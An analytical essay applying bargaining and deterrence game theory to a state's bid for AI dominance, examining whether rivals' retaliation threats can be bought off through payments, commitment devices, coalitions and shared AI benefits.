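Retaliation could be a long campaign of sanctions, sabotage or fighting, with many chances to stop. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) study this kind of threat by treating war as a series of battles with negotiations in between. Two states with limited resources dispute a prize. In each period, they can first divide everything they own, including the prize, in any way they both accept. Then each decides whether to fight, without seeing the other's choice. If neither fights, the war is over and the division stands. If either does, both spend resources on a battle, and one of them may collapse and lose everything to the other. A state that attacks while the other holds back cannot collapse in that battle.

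Peace is therefore dangerous, because each state is tempted to agree to a division and then attack by surprise. The expectation of a long and ruinous war could deter that attack. A threat to fight until one side is exhausted can be subgame-perfect, since a state that stops fighting alone only exposes itself to attack. But both states would be better off settling earlier, so Leventoğlu and Slantchev apply Farrell and Maskin's reasoning and count a threat as credible only if the two states would not renegotiate it. Each state can then credibly threaten to fight only until peace next becomes possible.

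In one example, two equal states each start with 30 units of resources and dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle uses up 1 unit of each state's resources and has an 18% chance of ending in a state's collapse. If the states could commit to fighting to the end, they could make peace after five battles. Without that commitment, they fight twelve battles and settle in the thirteenth period if neither has collapsed.

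By the twelfth period, the two states have 50 units left between them, counting the prize, so an equal division would give each 25. A state that accepted this and then attacked by surprise would have an 18% chance of taking the 48 units that remained after the battle. If the attack failed to finish the war, the two would settle in the next period for 24 each. The attack is therefore worth 0.18 × 48 + 0.82 × 24, or about 28.3, which is more than 25. This makes it tempting to attack, because the victim would agree to an equal division one period later instead of punishing the attacker.

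One period later, an equal division gives each state 24. If an attack in the thirteenth period fails to end the war, the next chance of a stable peace comes in the twentieth. The prospect of those extra battles reduces the value of attacking to just under 24, so the states make peace. By then they have used up 24 units fighting over a prize worth 12, and each ends up with less than the 30 it would have kept by giving up the prize at the start.

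A bid for dominance resembles the surprise attack in this model. If the rival threatens ten years of economic warfare, the leader will ask how soon the rival would accept a settlement, and may decide that the rival would fight for only one year or not at all. Once the bid has succeeded, it is sensible for the rival to limit its own losses, but the bid is more likely if the leader expects the rival to do so.

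Nuclear retaliation fits the model less well. Leventoğlu and Slantchev assume that a war can do more damage only by lasting longer, and they note that a nuclear strike could do enormous damage at once, which should make it easier to make a deterrent threat. Once the missiles have been launched, there is little left to renegotiate. But the leader in the running example makes its offer before the rival decides whether to launch, so a rival that pauses to hear the offer can still be bought off, however fast its missiles are.

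### Side payments that work as fines

The possibility of payment can also strengthen threats. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) add money to the repeated games that Farrell and Maskin studied. In every round, each of two players receives some wealth and can give any part of it to the other. Baliga and Evans prove that if the players are rich and patient enough, they can always find an agreement that passes the strong test, and that every such agreement comes close to the highest total payoff the players could achieve.

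The payments work because they reward the victim for insisting on punishment. In Baliga and Evans's agreement, an offender first goes through one round in which the players' actions are unfavourable to it and it also pays a fine. The two then cooperate again, but the offender hands over nearly all of its gains in every later round. The victim ends up better off than before the offence, so it has no reason to forgive. The offender keeps paying because refusing would restart the punishment.

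Baliga and Evans show that players cannot sustain constant cooperation by punishing offences only with larger and larger fines, because an offender can always refuse to pay. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if a player's partner always cooperates and the only penalty for cheating is a fine, the player can cheat, ignore the fine and collect 3 in every round. Each player would therefore need at least 3 a round to stay honest, or 6 between them, but cooperation produces only 4 in total.

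A fine must therefore be backed by a punishment that does not need the offender's consent. That punishment will usually be wasteful, but the waste can stop if the offender pays. In the AI example, the leader pays 65 only because refusing would cost it 100, and however well the rival bargained, the leader would not pay more than D. If better missile defences limited the damage from retaliation to 40, a rival with half the bargaining power would get 35. The leader would then gain 25 by bidding and paying, and it would still have come out ahead if the rival had retaliated.

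A rival that accepts payment in ten yearly instalments must remain able to do serious damage for all ten years to enforce the deal. If the leader's defences would make retaliation harmless after two years, the rival can enforce only the first two instalments, and the rest depend on the leader's willingness to keep its word.

### A contest with only one bid

Baliga and Evans's result requires several conditions, and a bid for AI dominance meets them only in part. The wealth condition may be the easiest to meet. Each player must have, in every round, more than three times the largest gain or loss the underlying game can produce. In the prisoner's dilemma above, where the largest payoff is 3, each player needs more than 9 units a round. A leader enriched by AI could probably pay very large sums, but the condition compares wealth with the stakes, so even a very rich leader fails it if permanent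 dominance is worth more to the leader than anything it could hand over.

The effect of patience is harder to judge. In a repeated game, cheating brings a quick gain and punishment comes later, so players who care about the future cheat less. But a decisive advantage benefits its holder for as long as it lasts. A patient leader values those later benefits more, so patience may make the bid more attractive.

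The result also depends on the game repeating forever, and a successful bid could end that repetition. In Patell and Guest's formal model of reassurance, one state gains a decisive advantage at a single point in time, unless a preventive conflict has already ended the game. After that point, the other state may have no later round in which to withhold cooperation or collect what it is owed. The leader has no reason to give most of its future gains to a rival that can no longer hurt it.

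Repetition is more plausible before anyone has a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause the development of frontier AI. If one country secretly advances, the other can restart its own programme, and it will want to if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk (the same condition as r > c). But this threat works only while there is time to respond. In the paper's illustrative calibration, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a secret effort would need less than six months. Voluntary cooperation stops being possible after about 19 months, because the time left to respond is then too short to deter cheating with monitoring that both countries consider worthwhile.

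Two countries in such a pause could fine each other for small violations, because each could threaten to resume the race if the other refused to pay. Gan's model does not include fines, but the threat to resume could serve the same purpose as wasteful punishment in Baliga and Evans. That threat would not work against a bid that wins before the other side can respond.

A single bid can still lead to a payment large enough to deter it. The rival in the running example does not need future rounds to make retaliation credible, since r is greater than c. But without repetition, it has no agreed rule that sends most of the gains to the victim after an offence, so it has to bargain for its share with a state that has just become the most powerful in the world. The leader still has 100 to lose, so its power does not settle the outcome. The rival's share could be high if it can make the last demand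 before deciding whether to retaliate, but it will get little more than 30 if it can only accept or reject the leader's final offer.

### When the payment is large enough to deter

A foreseen payment deters the bid, as a fine would, if it costs the leader more than the bid brings in. If it costs much less, it is a cheap bribe and the leader bids anyway. The bargaining share matters most when the price of acceptance is low. If r in the example were above 80, the price would exceed 60, and the leader would stay out even if it could dictate the terms. A more valuable bid is harder to deter. If G were 90, the rival would need more than six-sevenths of the joint saving to deter the bid, instead of three-sevenths.

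The leader also benefits when payments cost it little. Suppose, as in the earlier example of abundance, that meeting the price of 30 costs the leader only 3. Let b now be the rival's share of what the leader saves by settling. The leader's expected cost is then 3 + 97b, so the rival needs a share above about 59% to deter the bid. Abundance could therefore weaken the threat even if the rival bargains as well as before.

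The leader also has to allow for the chance that the rival refuses its offer. In the earlier case, where the leader knew only that the rival's price was between 0 and 60, its best offer was 50, which the rival refused one time in six. On average the leader then loses (5/6 × 50) + (1/6 × 100), or about 58. That is almost as much as the 60 it gains by bidding, so a little more doubt about the rival's price or temper would deter the bid. A leader certain that it could settle for 30 would expect a net gain of 30. The buy-off argument is therefore much stronger when the rival's price is well known.

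A payment that fails to deter the leader can still be large enough to compensate the rival for the harm. If the bid were worth 90 to the leader and the rival's share were five-sevenths, the payment would be 80, which is what the rival loses from the bid. The leader would bid and keep 10, and the rival would be no worse off. With the original gain of 60 this cannot happen, because any payment large enough to compensate the rival would exceed the leader's gain and stop the leader from bidding.

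## How a rival can resist being bought off

The buy-off argument assumes that a rival cannot bind itself in advance to refuse the leader's offer. In the running example, a rival that could would stay at 0 instead of ending at −50, because the leader would expect a refusal and not bid.

The economist Thomas Schelling argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

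A rival could use this tactic to make a large demand instead of refusing every offer. If it bound itself to retaliate unless the leader gave it at least 70, the leader would agree after a successful bid, because it would lose 100 from retaliation. But the bid brings in only 60, so a leader that foresaw the demand would not bid. Committing to a demand is also less dangerous than committing to refuse, since a leader that bids by mistake can still meet the demand. The danger is that the leader might bind itself too. If it had already made it impossible to give more than 40, the rival would retaliate even though both would have preferred a deal.

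### Automatic and delegated retaliation

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recounts how the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling doubts that such words are enough, because the other side will expect the government making the threat to reconsider at the last moment and give it "one more chance". An offer of payment makes that expectation more reasonable, since the government then has something to gain by reconsidering.

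A North Korean law of September 2022 requires the country's forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) interprets the clause as a way to deter strikes on the country's rulers. Kim Jong Un also presented the law as a defence against being bought off. He told the assembly that it drew a line "so that there can be no bargaining" over nuclear weapons, according to the news report *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. At the time, South Korea was promising massive economic aid if he began to give up the weapons.

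A law does little to bind a ruler who can change it. Davenport thinks North Korea's largely symbolic legislature is unlikely to stop the government from altering its policy. The country has since put its nuclear status and command procedures into its constitution. In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) takes this as a sign of an absolute, long-term commitment. But the revised constitution also drops the commitment to reunification with South Korea, as Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution*, and Kim could delete the nuclear provisions in the same way. Laws bind better when somebody else makes them. Schelling gives the example of American negotiators whose position Congress has fixed by law, when everyone can see that Congress will not meet again in time to change it.

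A ruler can also hand the decision to retaliate to someone else. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) compares several ways in which North Korea could retaliate if Kim were dead or out of contact. If authority passed to a named successor, that person might hold back in order to survive, and would be an obvious target for a leader's offer. If Kim instead gave officers authority in advance, retaliation would depend less on political calculation. But lower-level officers may know too little about the situation, which makes an accidental launch more likely. Under an automatic arrangement, troops would carry out an order Kim had prepared earlier. According to the article, the 2022 law comes closest to this, although officials whom Kim appoints still assist him from decision to execution.

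If someone can halt an arrangement, the leader can pay them to do so. In the house example, the third party collects nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet. The same could happen if the rival signed a contract to forfeit 90 to a neighbouring state whenever it accepted the leader's money. The rival's price would rise from 30 to 120, which is more than the leader would pay. But the neighbour gets nothing if the rival retaliates, so it might cancel the contract for 5, and the leader would spend only 35 in all. Schelling suggests making such bets with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation costs too much.

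Delegating launch authority to officers also changes whom the leader has to buy off, and an officer may accept far less than a country would. The leader would have to win over all ten officers if each could launch alone, but only one if every launch needed two particular officers to agree. A two-person rule therefore guards against accidents but makes retaliation easier to buy off. Schelling notes that rotating watchmen, or assigning them in random pairs, makes them harder to bribe, and a rival could rotate its launch crews for the same reason. It could also cut the crews off from outside messages so that offers never reach them, but then they would not hear that an alarm was false either.

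A device that nobody could halt would end bribery, but it could retaliate by accident. In the running example, if the leader would otherwise be certain to bid, a device that deterred the leader would be worth 50 to the rival. Suppose an accidental launch would provoke a nuclear reply, and the rival would lose 1,000 as a result. The device would be worth having only if the chance of an accident over its lifetime were below 5%. If the chance were 1% each year, the cumulative chance would pass 5% in the sixth year.

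A bid for dominance through AI would be an especially poor trigger for such a device. The North Korean clause responds to an attack, which sensors might detect. A laboratory breakthrough produces no explosion or missile track, and a machine would have to distinguish the bid from ordinary progress.

The leader might also bid because it had not understood the threat. Schelling recounts that American forces advanced towards the Chinese border in Korea in 1950 even though China had seriously tried to warn them that it would fight. The Americans may not have received, understood or believed the warning. With an irreversible device, a similar misunderstanding would lead to retaliation that neither side could stop.

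The rival's device can deter the leader even if it is imperfect or fake. If the leader expects to pay 30 when retaliation can be halted and to lose 100 when it cannot, it will stay out once it thinks the chance that retaliation cannot be halted is above three in seven, or about 43%. A rival could therefore keep a secret way of halting retaliation, as long as the leader doubted enough that it existed. That would be safer than an irreversible device, but a leader with much better AI might be much better at discovering the secret.

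Public pledges are a less drastic way to resist being bought off. Schelling observes that negotiators can make themselves visibly unable to concede by arranging to be accused of appeasement for every small concession. Union officials do something similar when they persuade members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for less than $2 an hour. But the employer can help them retreat from that position by offering fringe benefits that are hard to convert into a wage. A leader could likewise call its payment a joint research fund, which would let the rival's rulers deny that they had accepted money in return for holding back.

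### A reputation for punishing

States also carry out threats to protect their reputation. Schelling writes that the United States had to defend Berlin because the Soviet Union would otherwise have stopped believing American threats elsewhere. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private driver can, since it will have many more accidents to settle.

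Suppose that four other states might challenge the rival later, and that punishing the leader now would save the rival 10 for each of them. The rival's gain from retaliation, r, then rises from 50 to 90, and the least it would accept not to retaliate rises from 30 to 70. The leader gains only 60 from the bid, so it doesn't make the bid even if it has all the bargaining power.

The rival could protect some of this reputation without retaliating if later challengers saw that the leader had given it a lot in return. A secret settlement would do more harm, because everyone would see that the rival hadn't carried out its threat without knowing what it had been given. The rival would therefore want to publicise the deal if it was generous and hide it otherwise.

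A decisive advantage would probably end the series of challenges. The rival's safety from other states would then depend more on the leader than on the rival's own reputation. The extra 40 would disappear, and the offer needed to buy off the rival would return to 30. It could fall further, because the original 50 may already include some value for reputation. If that part were 25, r would drop to 25 and the leader would need to offer only 5. The rival would have the least reason to protect its reputation during its most important challenge.

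The leader would also have less reason to fear losing the rival's cooperation. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith give an example in which the threat of never cooperating again deters cheating only if a state values the next round at least half as much as the current one. If the immediate gain from cheating were seven times as large, that threshold would rise to 87.5%. A bid for dominance offers a far larger prize, and a leader that wins it may no longer need its rival's cooperation.

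McGillivray and Smith propose punishing the ruler responsible instead of the whole country, and stopping when that ruler leaves office. After the Gulf War, for example, Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because it refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When King Hussein died in 1999, they quickly offered the new regime money and trade. Elected rulers should fear this punishment most, because voters can restore cooperation by removing them. But it seems a weak deterrent to a bid for dominance, since voters would have to remove a government that had just made their country the most powerful in the world.

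A reputation earned before the bid might still help. If a rival has punished small offences even when this did it great harm, its rulers may care about revenge or honour, and a leader that believes this will expect to have to offer more. But those rulers could have been punishing offences only to discourage later challenges, in which case they would not have the same reason to punish the last challenge.

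### Several rivals at once

More than one state might threaten to retaliate. Suppose there are three rivals, each of which would hold back in return for benefits worth 30. The total the leader must offer depends on how many of them would have to act together to seriously damage it.

| Rivals needed for effective retaliation | Rivals the leader must pay | Total payment | Leader's result if it bids |
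|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3 | 90 | −30 |
| Any two | 2 | 60 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 30 | 30 |

More generally, if there are n rivals and retaliation needs k of them, the leader must pay n − k + 1 to prevent it. Three states with their own nuclear missiles could each do great damage alone, so the leader would have to pay all three. The leader would stay out, even though it could buy off any one of them. An embargo may need every major supplier to take part, in which case the leader can defeat it by paying one.

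When retaliation needs all three rivals, the payment could fall well below 30. A rival that joins in successful retaliation ends at −50, but one that holds out while another settles ends at −80 and can no longer demand payment for not retaliating. If each rival fears that another is about to settle, each will accept almost any payment to avoid being left out.

The leader might also pay less than 90 when each rival can retaliate alone. The price of 30 per rival applies if a rival benefits only from its own retaliation, as it would if it wanted revenge. If one rival's attack would win back something for all three, each would prefer to let another attack and bear the cost of 20.

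Rivals could agree not to make separate deals. If a member would lose 40 by breaking the agreement, the amount needed to buy it off would rise to 70, and the leader would stay out even if it had to buy off only one of them. But the other two would have to impose the penalty after their threat had collapsed, and the leader might now protect the state that broke the agreement. They might seek their own deals instead.

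*Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* (Ali, Miller and Yang, 2017) describes a similar problem among medieval merchants. When a ruler failed to protect merchants' property, guilds punished him by cutting off trade with his city, but individual merchants were tempted to break the embargo. A guild could discourage this by punishing merchants who dealt separately with the ruler. This was more likely to work for a guild than it would be for a coalition of defeated rivals, because guild members expected to need one another's business for years.

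Rivals could also share the losses they suffer by retaliating. Schelling points out that when unions pool their strike funds, each has less reason to avoid a strike. Suppose the leader would have to pay a total of 60 to buy off two rivals that could each retaliate alone, and 60 is exactly what it gains from the bid. If each rival promised to bear half the other's losses, the leader would have to pay each of them 40, and the total of 80 would deter the bid. The promise would have to hold even if one of the two had already taken the leader's money.

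### What the punishers can observe

Ali and colleagues are more hopeful about punishment by many parties. In their model, members of a community meet in pairs at random times. Each can make an effort that benefits the other more than it burdens the one making it, but first the two can renegotiate how they will treat each other. A member who shirks gains once, but risks one relationship if only the cheated partner responds and every relationship if the whole community does. The threat of wider punishment can therefore sustain much more effort, as long as members would not agree to call it off.

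If everyone can see what happens in every pair, the chance to renegotiate doesn't undermine cooperation. The community can punish an offender in the same way as Farrell and Maskin's two players. The offender works at its next meeting while its partner does nothing, and then normal cooperation resumes. Everyone else keeps cooperating in the meantime.

This does not work if each pair sees only its own dealings, because the offender's next partner does not know about the offence. The community can still punish by contagion, in which anyone who meets a shirker starts shirking on everyone else. But once two members both know that cooperation has broken down, they can privately agree to resume it, which makes the punishment milder. The community then sustains less effort than it could without renegotiation. Ali and colleagues show that the proportional loss of effort shrinks towards zero as the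 community grows. That helps little with AI, where the community would be small, since only nine states have nuclear weapons.

A leader facing several rivals is more like an employer with many workers, a case Ali and colleagues treat separately. The workers see only their own dealings with the employer, but they can warn one another if it fails to pay someone. Renegotiation does no harm here either. Workers can make separate deals with an employer that has cheated, but the employer must first pay wages for no work, on terms that leave it no better off than it would be without a deal. The prospect of such deals therefore doesn't encourage it to cheat.

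This works because each worker has something the employer wants, whatever the others do. Rivals that can each retaliate alone are in the same position. If retaliation requires all three rivals to act together, a deal with one leaves the other two with nothing to bargain with, so they cannot insist on harsh terms.

The rivals would also find it harder to keep one another informed. The workers in the model have no reason to mislead each other, but a rival that had taken the leader's money would want to hide the deal from partners who might punish it. Those partners might discover the deal only when the rival failed to join the retaliation. The employer in the model also still needs workers after cheating them, whereas a leader with superintelligence might be able to replace anything its rivals could refuse to sell, which would leave them with only their weapons to bargain with.

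## Money, technology and security guarantees as payments

A payment can fail because either side breaks its word. In the running example, the leader pays 30 and the rival then holds back. But once the rival has the money, it stands at −50 and could still retaliate, gaining 50 and losing 20, to end at −20. If the leader waits to pay until the danger has passed, it no longer has a reason to pay. The kind of payment matters as well as the amount. The rival has a reason to keep its word if the leader can stop the payment, but it can more easily trust a payment that the leader cannot take back.

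### What the leader could offer

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort the benefits that could be shared into three groups: the resources needed to build AI, access to finished AI systems, and money earned from AI. They write mainly about poorer countries, but they also consider a United States so dominant that it shares some benefits with its competitors, on conditions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe. They expect this to be politically harder and to raise more security problems than sharing with friendly states. The table covers these payments and two kinds of security guarantee.

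| Payment | Delivered at once? | Can the leader withdraw it? | Cost to the leader | Effect on the rival's power to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | Yes | Not once it is out of the leader's reach | The sum itself | Small, unless the rival buys weapons |
| Continuing share of output | No | Yes | Rises as the leader grows | Small |
| Access to AI services | No | Yes, almost instantly | Low | Falls if the rival comes to depend on them |
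| Model weights and know-how | Yes | No | Part of its lead | Rises |
| Medicines and energy technology | Designs yes, equipment more slowly | Only future designs, parts and repairs | Low | Small for medicines, larger for energy |
| Promise not to attack | No | Yes | Nothing until it wants to attack | None |
| Leaving the rival's arsenal untouched | The rival already has it | Yes, by disabling it or building defences | Its power to dictate to the rival | Preserved |

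Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may value cash more than goods worth the same amount, because they can spend it on anything. But a fixed yearly sum would soon be small compared with the leader's economy. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could plausibly raise growth to tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, a payment that began at 1% of the leader's output would fall to 0.07% after ten years. A payment set as a share of output would keep pace, but the leader could stop paying it at any time.

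Past promises to share money are not encouraging. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded this in 2023. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, with any excess to go to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors. Dennis and colleagues also discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. This would give a rival a stake in the companies, but most of them would be in the leader's territory and subject to its laws.

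The leader can provide access to AI services cheaply and cut it off easily. The rival would use the leader's models over the internet, while the models stayed on the leader's computers. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which plans around such access could end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdrew it, and that the provider could use this dependence to extract concessions. In the running example, suppose that the rival's economy comes to rely on the leader's AI and that losing it would cost the rival 25. Retaliation would then cost the rival 45 instead of 20, and its price of acceptance would fall from 30 to 5, so the leader could make smaller payments later.

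Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone with a copy can run it. A leader that handed them over could not get them back. Dennis and colleagues note that AI capabilities can be practically impossible to recall once they have spread widely. They also stress that each resource is worth much less without the others. A rival with the weights of a superintelligent model might have too few chips to run many copies of it. The leader could give away the weights and keep control of the chips, but a rival that understood this would value the gift less.

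Chips are an attractive payment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for governments to join the international AI institutions it discusses. It's easier to stop selling chips than to recover those already delivered, so a rival that received a large stock at once would still have it if sales later stopped. It could also use the chips to train its own models.

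Medicines come closest to a gift that is both permanent and harmless to the leader. The rival would keep a vaccine's design even if relations broke down, and could do little military damage with it. Dennis and colleagues see less risk of misuse in AI built for narrow purposes such as healthcare and farming than in general-purpose systems. Energy technology is more sensitive, since cheap power can run weapons factories and data centres. The leader could keep some control by releasing new designs gradually, so that a rival that retaliated would lose future medicines but not existing ones.

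Some of these benefits would reach the rival without any deal. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish deliberate sharing from the spread of benefits through markets. A rival has little reason to give up retaliation for a medicine it could soon buy anyway. But Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state could create something to offer by restricting trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread, then easing the restrictions in return for concessions. Easing them might even make the leader richer, because it would regain the profits from trade.

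Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) combines several of these payments in a draft treaty for a project led by the United States and eight other countries. Countries outside the project would qualify for benefits if they stopped training frontier models and did not attack project members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. Countries that did not qualify would lose all AI-related trade.

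The proposal also sets aside 10% of the project's equity for qualifying countries, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about a sixth of the world's population, would get slightly less than 1% this way, while the United States would have 52%. Nearly everything offered to non-members could later be withdrawn, but the United States could not do this alone under the rules, because deciding that a country no longer qualified would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

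The promise about sovereignty is only as credible as the leader making it. Patell and Guest describe private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", meaning they are so easy to make that they provide little evidence of what a state will do. Leaving the rival's arsenal untouched is more convincing, because the rival would keep the means to punish a broken promise. The Cold War offers a partial precedent. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

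However, the rival might not know whether its arsenal was still untouched. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised it. A leader could also make an arsenal useless without touching it, by building good enough missile defences. The guarantee would therefore have to limit the leader's defences as well as its attacks.

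### How shared knowledge can keep a bargain going

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines which payments would persuade a state that is behind in AI to stay out of a race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. The paper's model covers the period before a breakthrough, when the leader is ahead but has not yet won.

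Two states each have a stock of units of AI knowledge, and the leader starts ahead of the laggard. In each period, both decide whether to do research. Research costs 1 and has a fixed chance of producing one new unit, but it can also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be the breakthrough, and nobody knows in advance how many it will take. At the end of each period, the state that is ahead can share some of its knowledge.

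Knowledge also brings steady benefits. If both states have a unit of knowledge, they split its value equally, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets all of its value. Once one state reaches the breakthrough, neither has any more decisions to make. In every later period, the state that got there first receives a further benefit and the other suffers a loss.

Under the proposed bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share its last discovery, the one that produces the breakthrough. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the bargain ends for good and the race resumes.

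In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period. If the leader makes a discovery and shares an older one, each state gains 0.45 in every later period. The breakthrough is worth 1 per period to the winner and reduces the loser's payoff by 4. Research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so a leader working alone would take 25 periods on average to reach it. The leader accepts the bargain because it is then certain to win and avoids accidents in the laggard's laboratories. The laggard gets tested knowledge without paying for research and never falls further behind than it was at the start.

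That constant gap makes the bargain self-enforcing. If the leader stopped sharing, the laggard would still be close enough to race, and the leader would risk losing the breakthrough. A lump sum gives the laggard no reason to cooperate, because it can take the money and keep racing, like the rival in the running example that takes 30 and retaliates.

Ongoing payments of money solve that problem but can create another. The leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard does not, so the gap grows and the laggard becomes less dangerous. This lowers the most the leader would pay to prevent a race. Under some conditions, a laggard that was far enough behind would give up racing even without payment, so the leader could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing again before it fell that far behind. The leader would expect this too and stop paying even earlier. Reasoning backwards,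 the states may conclude that even the first payment is not worth making.

Money can work when discoveries are rare. The laggard can then expect to be paid for a long time, so it may be willing to wait even if a single discovery would end the payments. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments of money would work. Shared knowledge works and money fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is still far away, because the laggard can see that the leader will soon have no reason to pay.

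The bargain can also work despite some secrecy. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. The laggard may still have no reason to cheat if the breakthrough is far away or accidents are likely and severe. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader has to share one unit at regular intervals. This can work for a time, but a run of bad luck could leave the leader with nothing to share, and the laggard could not tell this from cheating.

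### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

Even a bargain based on shared knowledge depends on how far ahead the leader is. In the example above, the bargain works if the gap is two units. If the gap is one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. If the gap is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

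The effect appears only when ordinary AI knowledge is valuable enough that a laggard would keep researching no matter how far behind it was. If the knowledge is worth less than that, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without being paid. If it is worth too much, no bargain is possible at any gap, because both sides would gain too much by breaking it.

High stakes can make a bargain easier, as they do in this example, despite the usual fear that a more valuable prize makes cooperation harder. If losing the race reduced a side's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse it at every gap because it would have too little to lose from a race. The stakes have to be high for both sides, and the leader must still think it could lose.

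That condition is hard to meet after a decisive breakthrough. The race is over, and in the model the leader has no further decisions to make and shares nothing more. Extending the model would not by itself make the leader more generous. In the example, a laggard three units behind was already too far back to get a deal, and a rival facing superintelligence would usually be much further behind.

The gap might matter less for two reasons. First, espionage might let the rival catch up. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think spying could make any lead short-lived. Second, the leader might fear accidents. Stafford and Trager find that if accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share knowledge with a laggard, however far behind, to stop it from doing its own research. A victorious leader might pay for the same reason if it feared a desperate rival would build a superintelligence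 that nobody could control. It could also try to destroy the rival's project, but that might provoke the retaliation it wanted to avoid.

### When the rival's threat is to retaliate

After a breakthrough, the rival's ability to retaliate can give the leader a reason to keep paying, as its ability to race did before. In the running example, the leader would lose 100 if the rival retaliated, however far behind the rival was in AI, as long as the rival's weapons still worked. The leader could therefore pay the rival each year, and the rival could threaten to retaliate if the payments stopped. The rival would hold back because retaliating would end the payments.

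Whether this works depends on how long the weapons last. Suppose that both states value a gain next year at 95% of the same gain now, and that each year there is a fixed chance, q, that the leader's defences make the rival's arsenal useless. The leader then stops paying. Just after receiving a payment, the rival could gain 30 by retaliating, so the payments still to come must be worth at least 30. If V is the expected value of all the payments, including the one just made, the smallest workable V is given by

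0.95 × (1 − q) × V = 30

| Yearly chance that the arsenal becomes useless | Smallest yearly payment | Leader's expected total cost | Leader's result if it bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 35.1 | 24.9 |
| 40% | 22.6 | 52.6 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 33.2 | 63.2 | −3.2 |
| 70% | No deal | 100, from retaliation | −40 |

The faster the rival expects to lose its arsenal, the more it wants each year, because it has fewer years to collect. If the expected rate of loss is above about 47%, the payments would exceed the 60 the leader gains from the bid, and a leader that foresaw this would not bid. Above about 68%, they would also exceed the leader's losses from retaliation, so the two could not reach a deal. An offer therefore weakens deterrence most when the rival's arsenal is likely to last.

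A known date for the loss of the arsenal would be worse than an uncertain one. If both sides knew that the weapons would stop working in exactly five years, the rival would have nothing to wait for after the last payment and would retaliate just before the date. The leader would therefore not make that payment. A year earlier, the rival would know that no more money was coming, so it would have no reason to wait then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the arrangement would fail from the start, as in Stafford and Trager's model.

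These results assume that the rival knows how secure its arsenal is. Suppose it wrongly believes that the arsenal is completely safe, when the leader has a 50% chance of disabling it each year. The rival would accept 1.6 a year, and the leader would expect to pay only about 3 in total before it could stop paying. A leader that could secretly disable its rival's weapons could therefore buy the rival off very cheaply. If the rival suspected this, it would want far more money or might retaliate at once.

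### The cost of a trustworthy offer

The payments that a rival can trust most tend to weaken the leader's position. Model weights, know-how and large stocks of chips would stay with the rival even if the leader broke every other promise, but they would also help the rival catch up or build better weapons. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically, and the period after a breakthrough fits that description.

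Sharing too much could also restart the race. In Stafford and Trager's example, a leader that was two units ahead could keep the laggard out of the race by giving it one unit for each new discovery. If the leader gave away one unit more, the gap would shrink to one and the laggard would prefer to race. Dennis and colleagues also mention that shared technology might narrow the gap enough to draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

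A leader could avoid giving away technology by leaving the rival's arsenal untouched and offering benefits that the leader can later withdraw, such as money and AI services. The arsenal would give the leader a reason to keep providing the benefits, and the benefits would give the rival a reason not to use the arsenal. But the leader would have to give up the power to dictate to the rival.

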